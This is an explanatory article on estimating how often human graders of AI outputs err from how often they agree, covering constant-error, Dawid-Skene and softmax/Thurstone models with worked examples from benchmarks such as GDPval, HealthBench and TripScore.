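# Estimating how often human graders of AI outputs err from how often they agree

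## Grading AI outputs when there is no answer key

Companies that build AI language models pay people to grade what the models produce. These graders pick the better of two answers to the same request, or pass or fail a single answer. They often disagree, and much of this work has no answer key to show who was right. Statistical methods can still use the disagreement to estimate how often graders make mistakes. The problem is older than language models. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1979 method by the statisticians Dawid and Skene that estimates the true labels and each person's reliability together. How far to trust such an estimate depends on what one assumes about the graders.

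### The two grading tasks

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the two jobs pairwise comparison and single output grading.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that uses pairwise comparison, with professionals recruited from 44 occupations to judge work products such as spreadsheets and slide decks. An accountant, for instance, gets a request like one a manager might send, the accompanying files, and two or more anonymous pieces of finished work to rank. The main comparison is between a model's work and a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts grading the same piece of work agreed about 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

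In HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI, a physician reads a conversation, a model's response to it and one written criterion, then marks the criterion met or not met. The criteria cover things like emergency referrals and asking for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

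### Why the error rate matters

Developers train models on human graders' verdicts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe how OpenAI researchers built a summarisation system. The researchers collected people's choices between pairs of summaries and used them to train a reward model, a model that predicts which summary a person would prefer. They then trained the summariser to score well with the reward model. Every time a grader picked the worse summary, the reward model got a wrong training example.

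Human judgments are also used to rank models. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard turns people's votes between pairs of answers into win rates. GDPval's headline result in 2025 was that experts judged Claude Opus 4.1 to have matched or beaten the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and the accuracy of that figure depends on how accurately the experts judged.

Developers also use human labels to validate LLM judges, which are language models that grade in place of people, usually by checking how often the judge's verdicts match the labels. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses arithmetic to show the problem with this. Suppose the human labels are right on 90% of items. An automated grader that is always right will match the labels 90% of the time. But so can one that is right on only 80% of items, if it repeats all the human mistakes and also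 errs on another 10% of all items, where the humans were right. Someone who doesn't know the human error rate can't tell whether the 10% disagreement comes from errors by the grader or errors in the labels. Knowing that rate helps but isn't enough, because one also has to know whether the grader and the humans err on the same items.

### Agreement rate and error rate

The agreement rate, A, is the share of items on which two graders, judging separately, give the same verdict. The error rate, e, is the share of a grader's verdicts that differ from the right answer. Two sets of verdicts are enough to compute A, but computing e also requires deciding what counts as a right answer and then finding the right answer for each item.

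Published agreement figures don't always match this definition of A. HealthBench's 22.5% is the share of cases in which at least one of the two to five physicians disagreed with the others. Most cases have only two physicians, so counting pairs of physicians instead gives a similar disagreement rate of about 22%, which makes A roughly 0.78. GDPval's 71% is somewhat high because it includes half credit for ties, and the share of exact matches can only be the same or lower.

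A also varies widely with the task. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing professional work, pairs of human raters gave the same pass/fail verdict 99.8% of the time. The criteria are things like a computed value within a stated tolerance or a required field in a form, which leave little room for disagreement.

High agreement among graders does not guarantee low error. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a UCLA study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree and succeeded, but the coding scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that classification.

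Many papers report a chance-corrected statistic alongside A or instead of it, most often Cohen's kappa. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard definition, which in the notation used here is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where C is the agreement two graders would reach by luck if each kept to their usual mix of passes and fails but paid no attention to the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. No right answer appears anywhere in the formula, so two graders who make identical mistakes get a perfect kappa. Kappa also moves when the mix of items changes and the graders don't. Imagine two graders who each err on 5% of items, independently of one another. They agree on 90.5% of items whatever the mix. If half the items deserve a pass, kappa is 0.81, but if 95% of them deserve a pass, C rises and kappa drops to about 0.45, with exactly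 the same error rate as before. Real data show the same pattern. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of items for one two-way label, yet Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two graders) came out at 0.25. So a kappa of 0.25 does not mean that graders were wrong three-quarters of the time, and nobody can convert a kappa into an error rate without further assumptions about the graders and the items.

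### Three meanings of "the right answer"

Sometimes graders may have no answer key when they grade, but someone could in principle make one because the right answer is a fact that can be checked. Kraus and Kroll give the example of how often the name Susan occurs in a document. Resnick and colleagues mention tumours, which a biopsy or surgery eventually confirms or rules out.

The right answer can also mean the verdict the grader would reach on reflection. Guerdan and colleagues define a grader's "stable response set" as the options the grader would consistently endorse when doing the task carefully. An error is then a lapse, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong option when tired. Two graders can disagree without either making an error.

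Researchers often treat the verdict that most competent graders would give as the right answer. They collect several labels per item, take the majority vote and score everything against it. Some see the majority as a proxy for a hidden fact, while others would say there is no right answer beyond the majority view. Resnick and colleagues point out that both views are possible in content moderation, where a platform may hold that its policy determines the right answer for every post, or may treat a post as "somewhat dehumanizing" when 60% of raters see it that way.

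The error rate can depend heavily on the standard used to measure it, as an invented example shows. Five physicians grade a response against the criterion "the response states the correct maximum daily dose". The response gives the correct figure, which comes from a recently revised guideline. Four physicians remember the old figure and fail the response, and they would do so again after thinking it over. The fifth has read the revision and passes it. The error rate is 80% if the standard is the correct dose, because four of the five grades are wrong. It is 20% if the standard is the majority vote, because only the fifth physician disagrees with the majority. It is zero if the standard is what each physician would say on reflection, because none of them would change their grade.

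Chew and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real labels, though in a language task rather than in grading AI outputs. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same people reviewed the pooled labels and their written explanations and judged which were valid. Measured against the consensus label, an average labeller erred on an average item about 18% of the time (converted from the odds in the fitted model). Measured against the labeller's own later review, the rate was about 7%, with a wide interval (roughly 2% to 21%) because there were only four labellers. The choice of standard also changed which items looked error-prone. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error against the consensus, but about a third lower odds against the labeller's own review. Some of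 the ninefold increase is built in because the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the pattern of labels. The lower odds against their own review suggest that people stood by their readings of ambiguous items even when others read them differently.

Most grading of AI outputs mixes these meanings of "right". GDPval's experts consider whether a calculation is correct, which is a matter of fact, and whether the document looks professional, which may not be. Readers can't interpret an error rate for such a task unless they are told what "right" means.

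### From disagreement to error

When two graders disagree on a pass/fail question that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, even though nobody knows which. Counting disagreements therefore counts these errors, but it misses the items that both graders got wrong, because without an answer key those look the same as the items that both got right.

Assuming that graders err independently fills that gap. Two graders who seldom err will then mostly err on different items, so most of their errors will show up as disagreements. The number of disagreements can therefore be used to estimate how often the graders err, including how often both err on the same item. All methods for estimating error from agreement build on this inference, which depends on three assumptions.

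1. Graders err independently. One grader's mistake on an item must not make another grader's mistake on it more likely. Resnick and colleagues note that many models of label noise assume this and that it often fails in practice. Differences in difficulty are enough to break it when one lumps easy and hard items together, since a hard item trips up several graders at once. Difficulty clearly does vary. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on the borderline ones, and GDPval's experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The softmax choice model deals with this part of the problem by letting close calls produce more errors. It doesn't deal with shared mistakes, where most graders lean towards the wrong answer.

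2. Each item has one right answer. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this is very often false for AI outputs, because people can reasonably differ over, say, whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and a form that offers only "yes" and "no" hides the fact that both seemed reasonable. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split between physicians by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Some splits therefore seem to come from how the question was put and not from carelessness, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only around 3% of the variation in disagreement. Where graders hold different stable views (lasting disagreement), the inference still charges somebody with an error at every split.

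3. Most graders are right on each item. A split doesn't show which side has the right answer, so the methods have to assume that the truth usually lies with the larger group. More graders don't remove the need for this assumption. Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite panel is guaranteed to score a classifier as the true answers would, and that a panel of three can put two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would have put them in the right one. In the dosage case above, a method that trusts the majority would record one error and assign it to the only physician who knew the current guideline.

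## Turning an agreement rate into one error rate

The constant-error model is the simplest way to get an error rate from an agreement rate. It assumes that every grader errs with the same probability, e, on every item, and that graders err independently. It underestimates the error rate when some items are harder than others, but the more elaborate methods build on it.

Suppose two graders each pick the better of two answers. They give the same verdict if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². So

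A = (1 − e)² + e².

Expanding this gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)², and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If A is 0.73, then 2A − 1 is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and e is about 0.16.

Of that 16%, 13.5 percentage points come from the observed splits. The graders split on 27% of items, and one of the two is wrong each time, so the average grader is wrong on half of those. The other 2.6 points are e², the share of items on which both graders err. That figure depends entirely on the assumption that graders err independently, so it will be too small if they tend to make the same mistakes.

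The equation also has a second solution, e ≈ 0.84, because two graders who are each wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. Taking the smaller solution means assuming that graders do better than a coin flip. If A is below 0.5, the equation has no real solution, because 2A − 1 is negative. A measured value slightly below 0.5 could be due to sampling error, but a value far below it means the model is wrong for these graders.

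Sampling error in A can make the estimate of e imprecise. If the 0.73 comes from 150 pairs of answers, its standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 150), or about 0.036, which gives a 95% range for A of roughly 0.66 to 0.80. Converting both ends gives a range for e of about 0.11 to 0.22. With 600 pairs, the range for e would be about 0.14 to 0.19. The estimate of e also becomes more sensitive to errors in A as A approaches 0.5. A one-point change in the agreement percentage changes the error rate by about 0.7 points when A is 0.73, but by about 1.6 points when A is 0.55.

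### Graders who differ in accuracy

Now let grader 1 err at rate e₁ and grader 2 at rate e₂. The same reasoning gives

2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

One agreement rate determines only the product on the right. An A₁₂ of 0.73 fits two graders who each err 16% of the time, a perfect grader paired with one who errs 27% of the time, or a pair with error rates of 5% and 24%. No amount of data from these two graders will show which of them is better. But their average error rate must lie between 13.5% (one perfect grader) and 16.1% (two equal graders), so the formula for equal graders slightly overstates the average when the graders differ.

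A third grader solves the problem, because three graders have three agreement rates between them. Multiplying two of the equations and dividing by the third leaves only grader 1:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 80% of items, 1 and 3 on 72%, and 2 and 3 on 68%. The right-hand side is 0.60 × 0.44 / 0.36, or about 0.733. Its square root is 0.856, so e₁ is about 0.07. The matching formulas for the other two graders give e₂ ≈ 0.15 and e₃ ≈ 0.24. Grader 1 has the lowest estimated error rate because the other two each agree with grader 1 more often than they agree with each other.

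Estimating these individual rates takes more data than estimating their average, because the formula divides by an uncertain number. If graders 2 and 3 had agreed on 62% of items instead of 68%, with the other two figures unchanged, e₁ would be −0.02, which is impossible. With 150 items, that shift is only about one and a half standard errors. The average is more stable. Putting the mean of the three original agreement rates into the formula for equal graders gives 0.158, close to the mean of the three separate error rates, 0.155.

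Four graders give six agreement rates but have only four unknown error rates, so the model can be tested against the data. For example, (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₃₄ − 1) should equal (2A₁₃ − 1)(2A₂₄ − 1), since under the model both are the product of (1 − 2 × error rate) over all four graders. Three graders give only three agreement rates for three unknown error rates, which leaves no extra equation to check.

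### The TripScore calculation

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a version of this calculation in *TripScore*. TripScore is an automatic scorer for AI-written travel plans, developed mostly at the travel company Trip.com. To calibrate it, the researchers recruited 203 travel specialists with at least two years' professional experience planning trips. Three specialists separately judged each of 1,468 pairs of plans, all for destinations they knew. Both plans in a pair had already passed automatic checks for things like opening hours, so the specialists were judging quality. They could choose the first plan, the second plan or neither.

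Two specialists agreed 71.69% of the time on average. With three options the formula needs a small change, because two graders who both err may now land on different wrong answers. Write r for a grader's accuracy (1 − e) and K for the number of options. If a grader who errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, then

A = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1).

With K = 3 and A = 0.7169, r is 0.839, an error rate of about 16%. The two-option formula gives 17%, so the third option makes little difference. With this many pairs, sampling error shifts the estimate by only about one percentage point either way.

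The researchers then used the 0.839 to correct their scorer's measured accuracy. The scorer had matched the specialists' labels on 60.29% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the specialists' mistakes, so the scorer's true accuracy should be higher. If the scorer is right with probability m and errs independently of the specialists, it should match a specialist with probability

m × r + (1 − m)(1 − r) / (K − 1).

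Setting this equal to 0.6029 and solving gives m ≈ 0.689. Qu and colleagues report this as a "noise-adjusted" accuracy of 68.9%, which is 82.1% of the human figure.

This step contains a mistake. The equation describes a comparison with one specialist's verdict, but the researchers measured the 60.29% against the majority vote of three, which errs less often than a single specialist. If specialists err independently 16% of the time, as in the model, then whenever at least two of them agree, their shared verdict is right about 96% of the time. Replacing 0.839 with 0.96 in the equation lowers the scorer's estimated accuracy to about 62%, so the correction adds less than two percentage points instead of nearly nine.

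The assumption about wrong answers is also odd for this form. It implies that a specialist who wrongly rejects the first plan is as likely to call both plans unsatisfactory as to prefer the second. And the specialists were judging quality among workable plans, so it isn't obvious that every pair had a right answer.

Qu and colleagues checked their model against a second statistic, the share of pairs on which all three specialists agree. An accuracy of r = 0.839 implies a share of r³ + (1 − r)³/4, or 0.592 (the paper prints 0.594), and the observed share was 0.590. This close match is weak evidence for the model, because almost any model would have passed the same check.

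To see why, take the case of two options. Three graders can be compared two at a time in three ways. If all three agree, all three comparisons match. If they don't, the vote is two against one and exactly one comparison matches. Writing T for the share of items on which all three agree, the average agreement rate is therefore A = T + (1 − T)/3, which means that

T = (3A − 1) / 2.

This relation follows from counting alone, so it holds whether graders err independently, copy each other, or never err and only differ in taste. Comparing T with a prediction based on A therefore can't show which of these is true.

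A third option loosens this only a little, by letting all three graders give different answers. If they do so on a share U of the items, T becomes (3A − 1 + U)/2, which is 0.575 plus half of U at TripScore's agreement rate. The observed T is 0.590, so the specialists gave three different answers on about 3% of pairs, and the model predicts slightly over 3%. The check compares only these two percentages, so specialists with lasting differences of taste would also pass it if they seldom split three ways.

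### Separate rates for wrongly passing and wrongly failing

In pass/fail grading, a single error rate can hide a difference between how often a grader fails good outputs and how often they pass bad ones. A lenient grader may hardly ever fail a good output but pass half the bad ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave each observer separate error rates for each true category. They were working on patient records, including five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

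For pass/fail grading, the model gives each grader a probability u of passing an output that should fail and a probability v of failing one that should pass. There is one more unknown, the share s of outputs that deserve a pass. Graders are again independent once the right answer is given. The chance that graders 1 and 2 pass an output and grader 3 fails it is then

s(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)v₃ + (1 − s)u₁u₂(1 − u₃).

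The first term covers outputs that deserve a pass, and the second covers those that don't. Each pattern of verdicts has a similar equation, and fitting the model means finding the values that best reproduce how often each pattern occurred.

Without further assumptions, this requires at least as many freely varying frequencies of verdict patterns as unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count both for different numbers of observers. Two graders have four error rates, which with s makes five unknowns. They can produce four patterns of verdicts, but only three of the frequencies are free to vary because all four must add up to one. Three graders have seven unknowns and seven free frequencies. Four graders have nine unknowns and fifteen free frequencies, which leaves six for testing whether the model fits. So three graders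 are the minimum unless one adds further assumptions, and with exactly three, one generally can't tell from the data that the model is wrong.

Walter and Irwig work through an example in which three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three readers cleared 1,513 men, all three flagged 34, and they split on the other 145. The fitted model puts the share of men who really had thickening at 5.4%, with these error rates:

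| Reader | Flags a man without thickening | Misses a man with thickening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% |

The constant-error formula gives an error rate of about 3% for the same readers. That is about right overall, because nearly all the men were healthy and the readers rarely flagged a healthy man. But the readers missed a quarter to a third of the real cases, which the single rate doesn't show. Someone grading AI outputs for a rare and serious fault would care mostly about misses, and the miss rate is also the hardest to estimate. The standard errors of the miss rates here are 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the 1,692 men had the condition.

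Scoring each reader against the majority verdict of all three, including the reader's own, makes misses look rarer, because a majority vote counts a man as healthy when two readers miss him. Walter and Irwig also computed these simpler estimates and got miss rates of 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, each around ten points lower than the model's.

Dawid and Skene fitted their model by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing the right answers and estimating the error rates. For pass/fail grading it goes like this:

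1. Give each output a provisional probability of deserving a pass, such as the share of graders who passed it.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional answers. An output at 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a good output and 0.3 of a bad one. Work out s and each grader's two error rates on that basis.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recompute each output's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

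The third step takes into account which reader flagged a man, whereas a majority vote treats him as healthy if only one reader did. Using the rates in the table, a man whom only reader 1 flagged has about a 27% chance of really having thickening. If only reader 2 flagged him, the chance is about 6%, because reader 2 raises more false alarms.

Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they call "slow but sure", can settle on implausible answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for this family of models, notes that the procedure often produces error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and that this happened in Dawid and Skene's own examples. A few dozen verdicts are not enough to conclude that a grader never errs. The package defaults to a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior distribution over the error rates. These models also share the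 constant-error model's mirror-image problem. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, point out that they typically have two solutions, one with cooperative graders and one in which passes and fails are swapped and the graders are adversarial. They rule out the second by requiring each grader to do better than chance.

A more practical difficulty is that graders in a large pool may each make too few judgments to estimate their individual error rates. TripScore's 203 specialists made 4,404 judgments, which is plenty for estimating one pooled error rate. But each specialist made only about 22 on average, which is very few for estimating two rates per specialist.

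### Getting by with two graders

Many grading projects can afford only two graders per item, which leaves five unknowns and only three free frequencies to estimate them from. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solve this problem for medical tests by applying the same two tests in two populations with different disease prevalence. Each population supplies three free frequencies, making six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each population.

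In grading, the two populations could be batches of outputs from a strong model and a weak one, with the same two graders grading each output pass or fail. The batches need clearly different shares of good outputs, because if the shares are nearly equal, the second batch adds almost no information.

The assumption that error rates are equal across batches is harder to satisfy. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists it among the method's defining conditions, along with independence between the tests. It is doubtful for AI outputs because graders probably err less on a weak model's batch than on a strong one's. GDPval's experts, for example, agreed most about the weaker models. Choosing very different models makes the shares differ, as the method requires, but it also widens the gap in error rates.

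Another way to manage with only two graders is to supply some of the right answers. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, fitted the Dawid–Skene model to labels from two labellers, both language models. They used 400 human-labelled items to set the starting values, and priors that favoured accurate labellers. The two language models gave different labels for the type of programming task on about a third of 35,278 items. Agreement alone could not have shown which model to trust on those items, so that choice depended on the human labels and the priors.

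### Using the error rate in training

An estimated error rate can also change how developers train a model on the labels. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues use agreement statistics to correct training labels. Their main method assumes that all annotators have the same error pattern and err independently, that each is right more than half the time on every category, and that the true share of each category is known.

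They also cover the case where somebody has published only a Cohen's kappa. If there are C equally common categories and all mistakes are equally likely, the error rate is

e = (1 − 1/C)(1 − √κ).

For two categories, this is the constant-error formula again, because κ equals 2A − 1 when the categories are balanced. When they are not, the estimate can be far off. In the earlier example, two graders each err on 5% of items in a batch where 95% of items deserve a pass. Their kappa is about 0.45, from which the formula gives an error rate of about 17%, more than three times the true one. The agreement rate is the safer starting point when it is available.

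Bucarelli and colleagues use the error rate and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each label is right, then train on those probabilities instead of on a single winning label. Suppose three graders each err 16% of the time and the two options are equally likely beforehand. The majority's option is then right with probability 0.84 after a two-to-one vote and about 0.99 after a unanimous one. Plain majority voting would treat the winning label as certain in both cases, while using the vote shares would give it a probability of 0.67 in the two-to-one case.

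They compared this with five other ways of combining labels, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene, on images and tweets (not on graded AI outputs). Their method came first on every dataset, but its lead was small wherever real people had done the labelling. On CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs with three human labels each, the trained classifier reached 74.1% accuracy with their method and 73.6% with majority voting. On politicians' tweets in English, Greek and Spanish, their method led the next-best one by about 0.7 points in each language, while its own results varied by 2.6 to 5.1 points. The English annotators don't seem to have shared one error pattern, since their reported chances of labelling one of the three sentiments correctly were 93%, 75% and 77%. The biggest gain over majority voting, 73.6% against 68.2%, came on photographs of rubbish for which the researchers had simulated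 all six annotators and made them err independently.

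## A softmax model in which close calls produce more errors

Under the constant-error model, a grader is as likely to err on an obvious comparison as on a close one. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) applies that model to officials who compare pairs of policies. It then switches to "a more natural noise model", the softmax choice model, in which errors become more likely as the two policies get closer in value. The softmax model is also the usual model of human choices in AI training.

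### Perceiving quality with noise

The model describes a single comparison in three steps.

1. Each output has a quality, which is a number on a scale that nobody observes.
2. The grader perceives each quality with some random noise added.
3. The grader picks the output with the larger perceived quality.

Suppose two answers have qualities 5 and 4. If noise lowers the first by 0.8 and raises the second by 0.5, the grader perceives 4.2 and 4.5 and picks the worse answer. If the first answer's quality were 7, the grader would still pick it despite the same noise. The grader errs only when the noise favors the worse answer by more than the quality gap, d, which is more likely when d is small.

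The psychologist Louis Thurstone published this idea in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. He had noticed that people who judge the same pair on several occasions don't always give the same verdict, and concluded that their perception of each specimen fluctuates. He defined his scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The chance of choosing output 1 over output 2 is then

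Φ((q₁ − q₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the qualities, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise on each output, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The correlation r allows for noise that affects both outputs. A grader in a generous mood overrates both, for example, and the two mistakes largely cancel out in the comparison.

Every new pair could have its own r, which would leave more unknowns than observations. Thurstone therefore offered simpler versions. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and gives all outputs the same amount of noise. With that noise as the unit of measurement, the formula becomes Φ(d/√2).

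Case V can greatly overestimate the error rate when two outputs are nearly identical. Suppose one answer is a copy of another with an arithmetic slip added. The quality gap may be only 0.5, but a grader who reads them side by side will misjudge their shared text in the same way, so r might be 0.95. The full formula then gives a 6% chance of picking the worse answer, while Case V gives 36%. The softmax model has the same weakness because its error rate also depends only on the size of the gap.

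Thurstone's law describes one person who judges the same pair many times, but grading projects usually have several people judge each pair once. Thurstone thought the law would still hold for a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Graders who disagree about whether long answers are better than short ones would be such a group.

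### From normal noise to the softmax

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a different formula in 1952. Each option has a positive worth, u, and people choose option 1 over option 2 with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). If quality is the logarithm of worth, and d is the quality of option 1 minus that of option 2, this probability equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)), the logistic curve. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same form for any number of options from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available.

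Neither formula has a noise term, but both fit the three-step model if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which means it falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) reviews the proofs, but calls the distribution Weibull.

The calculation is short. If the noise on output 1 is x, the grader picks output 1 whenever the noise on output 2 is below x + d. Averaging the probability of that over all values of x, and substituting v = exp(−x), gives

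∫₀^∞ exp(−v(1 + exp(−d))) dv = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

McFadden also reports that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise produces Luce's formula. With just two options, it is enough for the difference between the two noise terms to follow a logistic distribution.

The choice between normal and Gumbel noise makes little difference for most pairs. After rescaling, the error rates the two models predict never differ by more than about one percentage point. On obvious pairs, though, one rate can be many times the other. When the gap is four times the standard deviation of the difference between the two outputs' noise, the normal model predicts one error in about 32,000 comparisons, while the rescaled Gumbel model, which gives a logistic curve, predicts one in about 900.

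The noise can come from differences between people instead of fluctuations within one person. McFadden points out that the mathematics is the same if each person has fixed preferences and the researcher picks people at random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, interpret the model this way. In their account, each grader's personal biases fully determine the verdict, and the randomness comes from which grader gets the pair. The softmax model can therefore fit a pool of graders who never change their minds, and it will count the minority's settled views as errors.

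### The noise parameter

Graders can be more or less noisy, so the softmax model multiplies the gap by a noise parameter, β:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

At β = 0 the grader is guessing, and as β grows the grader becomes almost certain to pick the better output.

Researchers in reward learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour, call β the "rationality" parameter. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) describes how the field came to use it. Early work assumed that a person demonstrating a task to a robot performed it perfectly. Several groups then adopted a model in which people choose better actions more often but not always, and β measured how close to perfect they were. The field later applied the same model to comparisons between two behaviours. Many papers left β out of the formula, which amounts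 to setting it to 1.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue for the softmax form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They consider a person whose choices fall short of the best option by a given amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the softmax has the maximum entropy, which means it requires the least additional assumption. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β.

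This holds for a single set of options, and using the same β for every pair is an additional assumption. Suppose a grader loses 0.2 units of quality on average. If the gap in quality between the two outputs is 2, the grader picks the worse one 10% of the time, and β is about 1.1. If the gap is 1, the grader picks the worse one 20% of the time, and β is about 1.4.

According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice treats β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. The paper proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. The value of β can matter a good deal. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a one, because the learning system then took people's mistakes as evidence of what they wanted.

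"Rationality" is a slightly misleading name, because a grader's β can't be interpreted without knowing the units of quality. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, note that the model depends only on the product of β and the quality gap. Doubling every quality and halving β therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### Error and agreement across many items

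On an item with gap d, a grader picks the worse output with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β|d|)).

The error rate, e, is the average probability of error over all items. Two independent graders with the same β agree on an item with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the agreement rate, A, is the average of that probability over all items.

In these formulas, the right answer is the option independent graders would choose most often, because the model gives every grader a better-than-even chance of picking the higher-quality output. That option may not be factually correct, as the example of the five physicians and the revised guideline showed.

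In an example batch, βd is 0.5 for a third of the pairs, 1 for another third and 3 for the rest.

| βd | Chance that a grader errs | Chance that two graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 91.0% |
| Average | 23.1% | 68.2% |

Applying the constant-error formula to the 68.2% agreement rate gives an estimated error rate of 19.8%, which is 3.3 points too low. The whole difference comes from pairs that both graders get wrong. Graders disagree on 31.8% of the pairs, and one of them is wrong each time, so disagreements account for 15.9 points of error under either model. Pairs that both graders get wrong add 7.2 points in the softmax model, where mistakes are concentrated on the same close calls, but only 3.9 in the constant-error model, where mistakes are spread evenly over all the pairs.

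The same thing happens with any mix of easy and hard items. Write t for 1 minus twice the chance of an error on an item, so that t is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain verdict. Then

A = (1 + average of t²) / 2 and e = (1 − average of t) / 2.

The constant-error formula uses the square root of the average t² where it should use the average t. The square root is larger unless t is the same for every item. So if graders err independently and share the same chance of error on each item, the constant-error formula can underestimate the error rate but never overestimate it.

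### A closed form for normal noise

If both the noise and the gaps follow normal distributions, a short formula connects agreement to error. The formula uses units in which the noise in a grader's perceived gap has variance 1, and it assumes that the true gaps have mean zero and variance s². A mean of zero is reasonable for pairwise comparison if the order of the two outputs is random.

Two graders looking at the same pair perceive the same true gap plus separate noise. Across items, the correlation between their perceived gaps is

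ρ = s² / (s² + 1).

The graders agree when their perceived gaps have the same sign. A standard result for two normal variables with mean zero gives the probability of that:

A = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A grader errs when the perceived gap and the true gap have opposite signs. The correlation between those two is √ρ, so the same result gives

e = arccos(√ρ)/π.

If A is 0.73, then arcsin(ρ) is 0.23π and ρ is about 0.661. Its square root is 0.813, which gives an error rate of about 0.198. The constant-error formula gives 0.161 for the same agreement rate. This ρ also implies that s is about 1.4, so the gaps in such a batch are typically somewhat larger than the noise.

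| Agreement rate | Error rate, constant-error model | Error rate, normal gaps and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.6% | 31.2% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 7.1% |

When graders rarely disagree, the error rate is about half the share of items on which they disagree under the constant-error model, and about 0.7 times that share under the normal model. This relative difference persists as agreement improves because, however accurate the graders are, a normal distribution of gaps always includes some nearly tied pairs, on which two graders will often err together.

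### Where the gaps come from

All these calculations need the gaps, which nobody observes. One option is to assume a distribution for them, as the closed form does. This requires no data beyond the agreement rate, but the answer then depends partly on the assumption. In the three-level example, wrongly assuming normal gaps and noise gives an estimated error rate of 23.7%, close to the true 23.1%. The gaps in a batch of obvious pairs and near-ties would be further from a normal distribution.

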